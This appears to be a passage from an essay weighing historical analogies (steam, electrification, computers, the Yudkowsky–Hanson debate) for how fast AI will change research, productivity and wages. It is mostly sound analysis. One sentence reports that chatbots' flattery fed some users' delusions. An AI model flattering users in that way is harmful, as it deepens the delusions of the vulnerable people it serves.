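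Much of the improvement came from Cornwall, which had copper and tin mines but no coal. Mine owners had to bring in fuel by sea, so they had a strong reason to save it. They paid Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton according to how far each engine outperformed an older one. *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine (Appendix G)* gives the standard as about 7 million pounds of water lifted one foot for each bushel of coal. The miners later complained that this was too low because it did not account for Smeaton's improvements. *The Cornish Pumping Engine* reports that 17 Watt engines averaged 19.6 million in 1793, almost three times the standard.

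*Collective invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2004) uses Cornwall as an example of competing firms sharing what they knew. Nuvolari argues that such sharing was a crucial source of innovation in early industry, though historians have paid more attention to patents. Engines improved a great deal in Cornwall, which was outside the coal loop, partly because firms shared their improvements. Both facts count against using steam as a model for a single laboratory that pulls ahead in secret.

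### Machines that made better machines

Machine tools came closer to improving themselves. Watt patented his separate condenser in 1769, but he could not get a cylinder bored accurately enough for a large engine. The ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a machine for boring cannon in 1774, and his methods soon produced the cylinders Watt needed. In 1776 one of the first commercial Watt engines began blowing air into Wilkinson's furnace, helping to make the iron for more machines.

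Screw-cutting lathes made another loop possible. They use one screw to guide the tool that cuts another, so errors in the first screw tend to reappear in the second. Around 1800 the toolmaker Henry Maudslay built lathes with unusually accurate guide screws. With care, a machinist could use such a lathe to make parts for a better one. These examples show that the loop existed, but they do not give a value for k.

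Such loops took decades partly because every round involved heavy physical work. Someone had to cast the cylinder, transport it, install the engine and train a mechanic to repair it. Much of what the toolmakers needed, including food, roads and money, came from outside the loop. Better lathes also didn't increase the number of engineers like Maudslay who could design the next ones.

However, a feedback loop that starts slowly will not necessarily die out. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which feedback barely strong enough to cause explosive growth may take many decades to show up in output. An observer in 1780 could not have told from the engines alone whether the process would fade or keep building.

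### Software that does not wait for mines

AI software could avoid many of these delays. Patel put the argument to Besiroglu and Erdil. Suppose a company's computers can run 1,000 AI researchers, who find a way to run themselves on a tenth of the computing power. The same computers can now run 10,000 of them, without anyone opening a mine or building a factory. Experiments also need less computing power, and the larger group can look for further efficiency gains. Besiroglu guessed that the cost of matching the original GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had already fallen about a hundredfold.

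David Roodman, whose growth model predicted an infinite economy, wrote with Lynette Bye for Epoch AI in September 2026 that AI was getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology, with its price falling thirteenfold in a year. At that rate, AI would improve as much in about 15 months as steam engines' fuel efficiency did from 1712 to 1850. Price and fuel efficiency are different measures, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it.

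Besiroglu accepted the logic of Patel's loop but doubted that thinking alone could keep it going, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments. He pointed out that important discoveries tend to come from laboratories with a lot of hardware, and said that existing estimates left it unclear whether researchers' effort alone would make progress accelerate.

Suppose the pace of research, R, depends on the number of researchers, L, and the amount of computing power, C:

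R = (½Lᵖ + ½Cᵖ)^(1/p)

Here p depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which makes p about −0.43. If computing power stays fixed and both inputs start at 1, ten times as many researchers make research 2.4 times as fast, and a hundred times as many make it 3.7 times as fast. Even an unlimited number could make it only about five times as fast.

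A fivefold speed-up lasting several years would still be remarkable. The limit also disappears if the elasticity is 1 or more. Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they rely on another analogy and use a figure from factories.

Patel cited a survey in which AI researchers told the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that with a thirtieth of their computing power they would still make about a third of their usual progress. Erdil replied that each researcher was imagining being the only one to lose computing power, and would still benefit from discoveries by colleagues who had kept theirs. No one has tested how much progress would slow if the whole industry had to make the same cut.

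Besiroglu conceded that a software-only explosion would be quite likely if human-level AI arrived by 2027, because so little hardware would exist by then that the progress must have come mainly from software. The dispute therefore depends heavily on when people expect human-level AI. Erdil expected AI to be able to do every remote job only around 2045, and *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years. Someone who shares the horsepower view but expects such AI much sooner has less reason to dismiss the software loop.

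Even if a software loop ran rapidly, its effects outside the laboratory would remain uncertain. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. In their preliminary analysis, the tasks that improve slowly are weak links that restrain explosive growth. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Both could be right, because Binder assumes that robots have taken over the tasks that would otherwise limit growth.

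### Karpathy and Patel on the 2% trend

In October 2025 Patel had a similar argument with Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had led Tesla's work on self-driving cars. This time his guest doubted that growth would speed up at all. Karpathy said that "we're in an intelligence explosion already and have been for decades", because people had been automating work since the Industrial Revolution. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in GDP figures and could not find it. He argued that each had spread so gradually that growth continued at about 2% a year, and he expected the same with AI.

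Patel objected that the trend began with the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from about 0.2% to 2%. He thought AI could bring a similar jump because it would replace labour itself. Karpathy answered that computers had also replaced labour, by taking over calculations and records that people used to handle, and the growth rate had stayed the same.

Those computers took over particular tasks, whereas Patel was imagining billions of AI workers who could start companies and find jobs for themselves. His scenario is much closer to Besiroglu's broad change than to one brilliant machine in a laboratory. Karpathy instead expected AI to do some things well, fail at others and spread gradually, and he mocked the idea of a "God in a box" that could solve any problem at once.

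Karpathy's search through the output figures is weaker evidence than it sounds. If older technologies were running out of improvements, growth might have fallen without computers, so computers could have contributed a great deal even though growth stayed at 2%. His search also covered a period when industrial growth was already under way, so it could not show whether growth can move from one rate to another.

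Patel cited as evidence Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which grew by 10% or more a year for decades, but they could adopt technology that richer places had already developed. An economy that already uses the best available methods cannot grow this way.

When Patel called the Industrial Revolution a jump, Karpathy said he was suspicious of the early records. Sloan (2025), in *Karpathy's keel*, also doubts that there was a discontinuity. In Clancy's British figures, growth rose fifteenfold over two centuries, so the rise could have been gradual. Patel agreed that nobody looking at 1770 or 1870 would have found one decisive invention. Karpathy said it was "really hard to tell", and that he understood Patel's view but didn't intuitively feel it.

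## Steam, electricity and computers as evidence that effects come slowly

Karpathy and Patel argued about the growth rate of whole economies. Economic historians have also estimated how much single technologies added to growth. They mostly compare steam, electricity and computers, which they call general-purpose technologies. Their estimates are the main historical evidence that AI will take decades to change output and wages.

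The usual definition of a general purpose technology comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*. The technology must be widely used and have plenty of room to improve, and its progress must make research more productive in the industries that use it. The two economists call this third property "innovational complementarities".

That property explains why a delay is likely. A better electric motor saves a little energy by itself, but the larger gain comes when somebody else designs a factory layout that only small motors make possible. The definition includes no timescale, and it is loose enough that other writers have added lasers, chemical engineering and the factory system to the list. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, worry that history is too short to contain so many revolutions.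 Calling AI a general-purpose technology therefore doesn't predict when its effects will arrive, and any dates have to come from the individual cases.

### Why factories kept their shafts

Until late in the nineteenth century, a typical American factory ran on one large steam engine or water wheel. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how it turned steel or iron shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole building.

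Electric motors entered factories around 1883, and at first owners used them to turn the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms.

This made some sense, because the owner had to change only the power source of a system that everyone in the building already understood, and wires could bring in cheap water power from miles away. Small workshops gained even more. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, quotes an engineer's 1891 calculation that five horsepower of electricity cost no more than the daily wage of the man who tended a small steam engine.

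In the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning almost a mile of shafting in total. A foreman could stop one group while the others ran, and such plants typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a factory's products. If it made up 2%, a 25% saving would cut the total cost by 0.5%, too little to justify rebuilding a factory.

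The final step was to give each machine its own motor. This usually cost more to install. A shared motor only had to handle the average load of its group, but individual motors each had to handle their machine's heaviest work, so total motor capacity was often five to seven times as large. In return, owners could arrange machines in the order the work followed, run cranes where the shafts had hung, put up lighter buildings, and move one machine without stopping the rest.

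In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% or 30% after converting to electric motors, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. A 25% rise cuts the cost of labour, machines and buildings per item by a fifth, and the saving on coal is tiny by comparison. The reports came from firms that had chosen to convert, and companies selling motors were keen to repeat them, so the average factory may have gained less.

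Even so, most owners waited. The economic historian Paul David (1990) used the history of the electric motor to explain why computers were taking so long to raise productivity. His main explanation, which *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes, is that it was unprofitable to replace factories that still worked. The price of power also mattered. According to David and Wright, the real price of utility power fell substantially only from about 1914 to 1917. Some owners never converted, and one shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its long shafts in 1962.

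The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing. The last two columns give the change over the ten years before each date.

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machines | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | +15% | −10% |
| 1909 | 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1919 | 53% | +12% | −18% |
| 1929 | 78% | +72% | +52% |

Electricity's share of factory power rose from a twentieth to more than half with no visible effect on productivity growth. Output per hour then rose by 72% in ten years. A forecaster in 1919 who had only the first three rows of the table could reasonably have concluded that electric motors were a disappointment, although Crocker had summarised reports of large gains in individual factories as early as 1901.

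David and Wright found that productivity growth picked up in 13 of 14 broad groups of industries in the 1920s, so the cause must have been something that nearly all of them shared. Electricity is a good candidate, because the industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital. But labour also became more expensive. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage, relative to prices in general, was 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. This gave owners more reason to save labour. Workers also changed jobs less often, and money for new plants was easy to find. David and Wright think the surge needed electricity and all of these other conditions together, so forty years is an unreliable estimate of how long a technology takes to raise productivity by itself.

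### What steam contributed, by period

Steam took longer. Nicholas Crafts's finding that it added little before 1830 comes from a calculation that splits the growth of British output per worker into parts. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives these contributions, in percentage points a year:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
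| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Even at its peak, steam raised output per worker by only about 8% over twenty years, and most of that came from railways.

Part of each figure comes from workers having more steam power to use. To estimate it, Crafts multiplied the growth in steam horsepower per worker by the share of national income that steam engines earned. From 1760 to 1800 the growth was 4.3% a year and the share was 0.1%, so the contribution was 0.004 percentage points. From 1870 to 1910 the growth was slightly slower, at 3.9%, but the share was 2.2%, so the contribution was about twenty times as large, at 0.09 points. A technology can therefore grow quickly for forty years and hardly affect the national figures if it starts with a very small share of national income.

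The rest comes from steam power getting cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910 the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. Britain had about 9.7 million steam horsepower in factories and mines by 1910, so the yearly saving was about £38 million, or 1.8% of national output. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year.

These estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as those from factories clustering in cities. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850 and may have been substantial afterwards. If so, steam had a larger effect than the table shows, but the effect did not come any earlier.

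He puts the lag at about 80 years from Watt's engine, against about 40 years for electricity from the first commercial power stations. But the 80 years include both the time steam took to become worth adopting and the time users then took to adopt it. In a Lancashire cotton mill, a horsepower of steam cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, so mill owners who kept using water were not being slow to adapt. In 1830, water wheels still supplied as much of Britain's power as steam did. High-pressure steam became worth using in the mills only after a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s, and the annual cost per horsepower then fell to £13.40 by 1850 and £8.00 by 1870. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, the journal version of the work, likewise says that steam reached its potential only with high-pressure steam after 1850.

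Most of the 80-year delay was spent waiting for a good enough engine, and adoption was fairly quick once people had one. How this applies to AI depends on whether current systems are already good enough. If they resemble Watt's engine, they still have to improve and then be adopted. If they resemble the high-pressure engines of 1850, the steam record suggests that large effects could arrive within ten or twenty years.

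### Computers in the productivity figures

The economist Robert Solow joked that people could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of electric dynamos. At that time only 3% of American homes had electric lighting.

Crafts doubted that there was much of a puzzle. His 2003 paper uses estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel for American businesses outside farming, again in percentage points a year:

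| Period | Contribution of computers, software and telecoms | Total growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| 1991–1995 | 0.87 | 1.54 |
| 1996–2001 | 1.79 | 2.43 |

Computers and related equipment already accounted for half of all productivity growth in the years when Solow could not see them in the productivity statistics. Total growth was low because everything else was improving slowly.

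The first figure in the table, 0.68, is larger than steam's contribution in any period. Part of the gap comes from how American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which Crafts estimates adds a little under 0.2 points in total. Without this adjustment, computers would still be ahead of steam at its peak. Crafts (2001) had reached a similar conclusion in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* by comparing all three technologies. He thought the odd thing was how much people had expected from computers so soon.

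### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known use of this history against forecasts of rapid change is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They use "normal" to mean that people should think of AI as a tool that spreads through society, not as a new kind of being that might become superintelligent. The term does not imply that AI will be unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. According to the Berkman Klein Center's notice for a talk by Arvind Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he expects the impacts to unfold slowly even if they are transformative.

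Their argument depends on distinguishing stages that people often treat as one. Narayanan gives an example of each in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Large language models are an invention, and a code editor that uses one is a product. In early adoption, individuals start using the editor to make simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, people change what they do because of the technology. His example is software tailored extremely closely to each user.

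A hospital that wants AI to write its discharge notes could face delays at each stage. First, a laboratory has to invent a model that can summarise a medical record, and some of its faults will appear only when people use it. Then a company has to turn the model into a product that works with the hospital's records and almost never leaves a drug off the list. Narayanan stresses that the gap between model and product is large, and that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. The doctors then have to learn which mistakes to look for, which takes practice on real patients. Finally, the hospital has to decide who is responsible for an error, change its staffing, and satisfy insurers and regulators, much as factories had to rearrange their machines after the drive shafts were gone.

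If the four stages took one, two, four and eight years, infinitely fast AI research would eliminate only the first, and the hospital would finish in 14 years instead of 15. A review of the argument in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes the later stages as bound to human speed, so buying more chips cannot speed them up. The argument is strong because it requires only that people and institutions remain in charge of the later stages. It can hold even if AI keeps improving and becomes better than people at most tasks.

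Narayanan and Kapoor write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about how to prepare for an industrial world, but nobody could have foreseen electricity or computers. Jotwell takes them to mean that laws against catastrophic harm from very advanced AI would be premature, because such laws would address the wrong problems. This argument is close to Cochrane's about the steam engine. Both assume that there will be time to respond once the problems are clear.

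*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, emphasises that nobody can work out a technology's social effects from the technology alone. Most observers did not expect that so many people would form attachments to AI companions, or that chatbots' flattery would feed some users' delusions. Many did expect AI to manipulate elections, which the guide says had not happened. These are good examples of unpredictability, but the attachments and delusions fit poorly with the claim that effects come slowly. They appeared within three years of ChatGPT's release, because people could confide in a chatbot without waiting for a hospital or court to reorganise.

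*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people, including the reply's own writer, would like it to be true. That may well be so, but it doesn't make the essay wrong. The reply's more serious objection is that superintelligent AI would bring changes too great for the comparison to hold. The slow later stages in the essay depend on people to carry them out, so the two sides mostly disagree about whether AI could take over those stages too.

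### Could AI spread faster than electricity did?

One reason to think so is that the lag fell from about 80 years for steam to about 40 for electricity. If it halved again, AI would have its largest effects about 20 years after its first commercial use. Two lags are very little evidence, though, and both depend on the starting date chosen. The lag for steam is almost 140 years if it is measured from Newcomen's engine of 1712 instead of Watt's.

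Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, accepts the general pattern in an essay for Roots of Progress (2024). Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so he guesses AI will take decades. He adds that the path can be indirect. For example, the best way to run a factory with an early steam engine was to have it pump water back upstream to a water wheel. Railways at first increased the number of horses, because horses were needed to carry goods from the station.

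Crawford also pointed to AI's poor memory and weak planning. That part of his argument is much weaker now that coding agents carry out long tasks and edit whole files, but this doesn't affect his examples of steam and horses.

David attributes the delay mainly to owners already having factories that worked. An insurance office can start using AI without knocking down a building, because the software runs on computers it already owns or on someone else's. This is a better reason than the trend to expect a shorter lag. But the office still has to find its equivalent of the new factory layout, and perhaps nobody knows yet what that is.

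AI might also help firms adopt it. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, a language model can write the code that links two databases, draft new procedures and answer the staff's questions. Suppose a firm needs 12 months to connect a new system to its old ones, six months to train people and 12 months to get approval from regulators and insurers. If AI cuts the first two to a third, the project takes 18 months instead of 30, but it can never take less than 12 unless the approvals get faster as well. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore holds in industries where approval is most of the wait, such as medicine, but is much weaker for a small design firm that needs approval only from its clients.

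The adoption figures for 2026 give some support to both sides. The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI has risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years, whereas electricity took ten years to go from 25% to 53% of factory power. But the comparison makes AI adoption look further along than it is, because a firm can answer yes even if it uses AI only for a few minor jobs, while the horsepower figures measure how much of the work electricity did.

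*The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit did not rise. The early rows of the electricity table also show adoption without a matching gain, so an optimist can say that AI is where electricity was in 1909. But the figures would look the same if AI were not worth much to these companies. Profit is also an imperfect test, because a firm whose rivals have the same tools may have to pass its savings on to customers.

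This evidence doesn't show how fast AI companies themselves can move, because a company can use its own invention without waiting for anyone else. General Electric was running its Schenectady works on groups of electric motors by 1892, when American factories got at most a few percent of their power from electricity. An AI company's engineers can start using a new tool the day they write it, without having to persuade an outside customer such as a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor's stages are therefore a much better guide to the wider economy than to AI research.

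Laboratory research and adoption outside the laboratories are still connected through money. Laboratories need chips and power stations, and in the long run customers have to pay for them. If adoption is slow enough, investors may lose patience before the research reaches the point its supporters expect, much as Engelbart's sponsors did. But if investors are willing to pay in advance, as they did for Britain's railways, it may be many years before slow adoption holds the laboratories back.

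### The argument over British wages

People also use early industrial Britain to predict who will gain while AI spreads, but they disagree about what happened there. On one account, wages hardly rose between about 1790 and 1840, while output per worker grew. Historians call this "Engels's pause", after Friedrich Engels, who wrote a grim description of the industrial poor. James Pethokoukis, a commentator usually optimistic about technology, has warned that AI could bring a similar period, and that this time politicians might slow the technology instead of waiting for the benefits.

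ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* argues that the pause is at best doubtful. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours rapid innovation, cites one study in which workers' material gains after 1820 were even larger than optimists had claimed, and another in which labour's share of national income changed little between 1820 and 1870. Both are relevant, but they mostly concern the years after 1820 and leave the first thirty years of the supposed pause unresolved. ITIF also blames bad harvests and debts from the Napoleonic Wars, which concedes that times were hard but attributes the hardship to other causes. It adds that Engels's writing deserves suspicion because of what his followers later did, but their actions are not evidence about what workers earned during the

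period.

According to ITIF's article, output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year from 1770 to 1830. At 0.4% a year, it would rise by about 22% in fifty years. Wages would have risen by the same 22% if they had kept up with output, and not at all if employers had kept the whole gain. So the two sides are arguing over roughly a fifth of a worker's pay, spread over fifty years. To measure that, historians divide money wages by a price index pieced together from scattered records of bread, rent and clothing prices. An error of 0.4% a year in the index is enough to make flat wages look as if they had kept up with output, or the reverse.

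Both accounts could be right. Suppose output per worker and money wages each rise by 20% while average prices stay level, because cloth gets cheaper and bread gets 20% more expensive. Labour's share of national income is unchanged, as in the study ITIF cites. But a family that spends nearly all its money on bread can buy no more than before, which is the pause Engels's readers have in mind.

The policy lessons are at least as uncertain as the wage figures. People who believe in the pause might want to slow AI down, or to share its gains early so that nobody tries to slow it down. Those who doubt it might say that machines were good for workers from the start, but Crafts's estimates make that hard to maintain, at least for steam. Before 1830, steam added no more than about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, too little to have made the average British worker noticeably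 richer.

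## The argument that no past technology is similar enough

Steam engines, factories and early computers are a guide to AI only if AI resembles them in the ways that matter. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that it does not, because people did the inventing in every earlier case. He saw no reason for the pace they set to continue once the inventors were machines that could redesign themselves. Hanson replied that almost anything looks new to people who focus on its new features, and that economists who study growth already had ideas general enough to cover AI.

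The argument was mostly about method, but the forecast depended on it. In the book of his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

### Three kinds of problem

Yudkowsky thought that the right way to forecast depends on the problem, and he described three kinds.

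Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "strong inside view" for predicting an outcome from a precise understanding of a problem's parts. Engineers could plot the path of the first Moon rocket before launch, without earlier Moon rockets for comparison, because they knew how gravity and thrust would act on it at every moment.

Other problems, such as kitchen renovations, closely resemble earlier ones but tend to go wrong in ways nobody foresees. For these, Yudkowsky recommended the outside view. Extra detail can even make an inside view worse. He notes that when people picture where and how they will do their Christmas shopping, their estimates of when they will finish become more optimistic and less accurate.

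In the remaining problems, the underlying causes differ from those in earlier cases, and nobody understands the parts well enough to calculate the result. For these problems Yudkowsky recommended a "weak inside view", which means working out roughly what the new causes would do and drawing a conclusion only where the arguments strongly favor one side. He was willing to say that progress should speed up, but not that a doubling time should halve.

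He put self-improving AI in this last group. But overconfident people also think their own case belongs there. Hanson warned that they usually defend an inside view by explaining why the present case is an exception, as investors did when they claimed that the old rules didn't apply to internet companies. Yudkowsky suggested that a case is probably new if everyone who takes the outside view compares it to a different set of past cases. This test is some help, though people can also disagree about the right comparison for an ordinary case.

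### Moore's law with faster engineers

Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the trend in which the number of transistors that fit on a given area of chip doubles about every 18 months. In 2001 he met the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had drawn a chart that extended the growth of computing power at the same pace past the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same once minds that powerful existed. Kurzweil answered that those minds were what would keep the trend going.

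Yudkowsky thought this got cause and effect backwards. Engineers produce Moore's law, so faster engineers should speed it up. He accepted extrapolating the trend from 2008 to 2015, because the same sort of people would still be designing the chips, but he objected to extrapolating it across a change in who was doing the thinking.

Suppose that the engineers are themselves programs running on the latest chips. The first doubling of computing speed takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. If this pattern continues, computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky did not accept this as a forecast, but he thought it was a good hint that research should go much faster if researchers could use their results to speed up their own thinking.

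The infinity disappears if some of the work can't be hurried. In the last column of this table, building and testing equipment takes three of the original 18 months, and it still takes three months however fast the engineers think.

| Doubling | Months if all the work speeds up | Months if three cannot be shortened |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 18 |
| Second | 9 | 10.5 |
| Third | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Fourth | 2.3 | 4.9 |
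| Tenth | 0.04 | 3.03 |

In the last column, progress still ends up six times as fast as before, so Yudkowsky's claim about the direction holds. But growth becomes steady again at the new pace. Even engineers who thought a million times as fast as people, completing a year of thought in 31 seconds, would need three months for each doubling.

Chips might also get harder to improve as they get better. Kurzweil's answer seemed to imply that the difficulty would rise exactly as fast as the engineers got smarter, which Yudkowsky thought would be a remarkable coincidence. The history of the chip maker Intel gives Yudkowsky some support, because the research spending it needed to keep up with Moore's law has doubled more slowly than the power of its chips. Suppose each doubling in power takes one and a half times as much research as the last. Engineers who run on the chips and think twice as fast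 after each doubling would still finish the next one in three quarters of the time. They would slow down only if each doubling took more than twice as much research as the last.

Yudkowsky himself noticed a weakness in this evidence. Intel may have set its research budget to meet the industry's expectations of Moore's law. If so, the smooth line partly reflects a business decision, and it doesn't show how fast chips would have improved if Intel had spent twice as much. A company with faster engineers might then employ fewer of them and keep to the old schedule.

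### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky found a respectable version of his argument in economics. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas criticised the use of the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation was higher. Governments had hoped to use it to lower unemployment by accepting a little more inflation.

Suppose workers expect prices to rise by 2% a year and accept pay rises to match. If the central bank lets prices rise by 5%, firms earn more from what they sell while wages lag behind, so they hire more people. But workers eventually come to expect 5% and ask for pay rises to match, so the extra hiring stops while inflation remains at 5%. The Phillips curve described how people behaved under one policy, and their behaviour changed when the policy did. Lucas concluded that economists should model the things that stay fixed when policy changes, such as what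 people want and what technology allows.

Yudkowsky compares Moore's law and the growth rate of the world economy to the Phillips curve. People recorded both trends while human brains stayed the same, so the trends might not hold for minds that can become faster, larger or better designed. He wanted a model of how much thinking each improvement takes, because such a model might still apply after the thinkers had changed.

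The parallel is good, but it supports only part of Yudkowsky's case. Lucas gave a reason to expect old patterns to break when their causes change, but that reason alone can't predict the direction or size of the break. Economists need a deeper model for that, and they can test theirs on many countries and policy changes. Nobody had comparable data on how research speeds up when the researchers get smarter. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to so little evidence and have plenty of room to go wrong.

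The critique also applies less to Hanson than to Kurzweil. Hanson looked for a pattern in how growth sped up when foraging gave way to farming and farming to industry, rather than extending one trend, and each of those changes altered the causes of growth. A pattern that has held through two such changes is more likely to hold through another, although two is a very small number. But humans did the thinking throughout. The thinkers changed only when humans arrived, and for that transition Hanson had to compare the growth of animal brains with the growth of economic output.

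Yudkowsky similarly complained that Hanson's models of brain emulations included the gain from having more minds but left out the gains from faster, larger or better-designed ones. Commenting on a draft, Hanson replied that leaving something out of a model doesn't mean thinking it negligible, and that every model leaves out important things. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought these omissions all made the forecast too low. He is probably right about those three, but a simple model can also leave out obstacles, which would make the forecast too high.

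### What makes two things similar

Hanson disliked Yudkowsky's framing of the choice as one between shallow analogies and deep causes. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he argued that all predictions rely on abstractions, meaning descriptions that ignore some details to bring out others. In his example, a person working out how hard a hammer hits needs to know its length, the weight of its head and how much it bends. To decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm, it is enough to know that it is long and conducts electricity. Its colour and texture matter for hanging it on a wall, and for that purpose a hammer might really be similar to a mask.

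So no feature is deep or shallow in itself, and the details in which AI is new don't make the past useless. Hanson thought the important features of Yudkowsky's scenario were a sudden speed-up in growth, a new channel of feedback, and a largely self-contained system whose abilities depend on what it knows. Economists already had ideas, tested by thousands of researchers over decades, for describing such systems. Yudkowsky relied on ideas that he had mostly developed himself and that few others had tried.

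Yudkowsky answered that people have to decide which features matter, and that they do so by thinking about causes. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. But a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and would be extremely annoying to carry. Anyone who imagines packing it can see that shape matters too. In the same way, a person who groups AI with farming and industry has already made a judgement about what causes growth. Yudkowsky also pointed out that Hanson had examined the hammer directly in every example, and had never predicted anything about it by grouping it with other objects.

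I think both points are hard to fault, and they fit together. People need causal reasoning to choose their comparisons, as the couple did when they asked which neighbours had knocked down a wall. But causal reasoning also uses general ideas, which are more trustworthy if people have tried them on other cases. Because new theories are easy to invent, Hanson made it a rule in a later post that forecasters should test them on familiar things before applying them to distant ones. When companies asked him whether prediction markets could forecast the far future, he said yes, but told them to test the method on questions that would soon have answers.

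Yudkowsky asked how the rule would have worked before there were humans, and which ideas an observer could have tested by then that would have predicted human intelligence. Hanson admitted that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This means that careful use of tested ideas can miss a very large change, but it doesn't show that untested ideas would have caught it.

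### Why Yudkowsky compared AI with the dawn of life

Yudkowsky thought only the origin of life was comparable in size to self-improving AI. He rejected comparisons with farming, industry and even the first humans.

Before life, he wrote, nothing in the universe built on its own successes. A star that burned unusually long did not make the next star burn longer. Then a molecule, or a ring of chemicals that helped to produce one another, began making copies of itself. Some copies contained errors, and a few of those copied themselves better than the original. Each success became the starting point for further searching, which mattered more than the number of copies. No one could have predicted this change from earlier trends.

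Since then, in his account, the things that do the designing have rarely changed. Natural selection produced cats without the cats altering natural selection. Humans produced science and machines with the same kind of brain the first farmers had. He compared this to someone jumping from island to island, finding better islands but never getting better legs. Two exceptions were sexual reproduction, which changed how natural selection worked, and science, which changed how people look for answers. A fully self-improving AI could change everything about how it thinks.

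The comparison does not establish how large the event would be. Hanson pointed out that a system that can change itself may lack the wisdom to do so usefully, as happened with Lenat's Eurisko. Yudkowsky admitted that if he had watched the first replicator, he might have expected it to stop at the walls of its tidal pool. The weak inside view could therefore have failed badly on the one event he thought comparable, so it is not obviously a safer guide to AI.

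### Fossils, farms and factories

Hanson drew a testable prediction from Yudkowsky's account. If changes to the designer matter most, the greatest speed-ups should have come with the start of natural selection and of human culture. Cells, sex, writing and science should have brought the next greatest, and ordinary inventions should have mattered much less.

He started with fossils. One list gave five dramatic events:

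- the first cells, 3.8 billion years ago
- thread-like chains of simple cells, 3.5 billion
- more complex single cells, 1.8 billion
- sexual reproduction in complex cells, 1.1 billion
- animals, 0.6 billion

Hanson counted perhaps two of the five in Yudkowsky's middle group and none in the top group. He acknowledged that the fossil record is poor. The list could hardly have favoured Yudkowsky anyway, because the first replicators came before cells and left no fossils, and the list stops long before humans.

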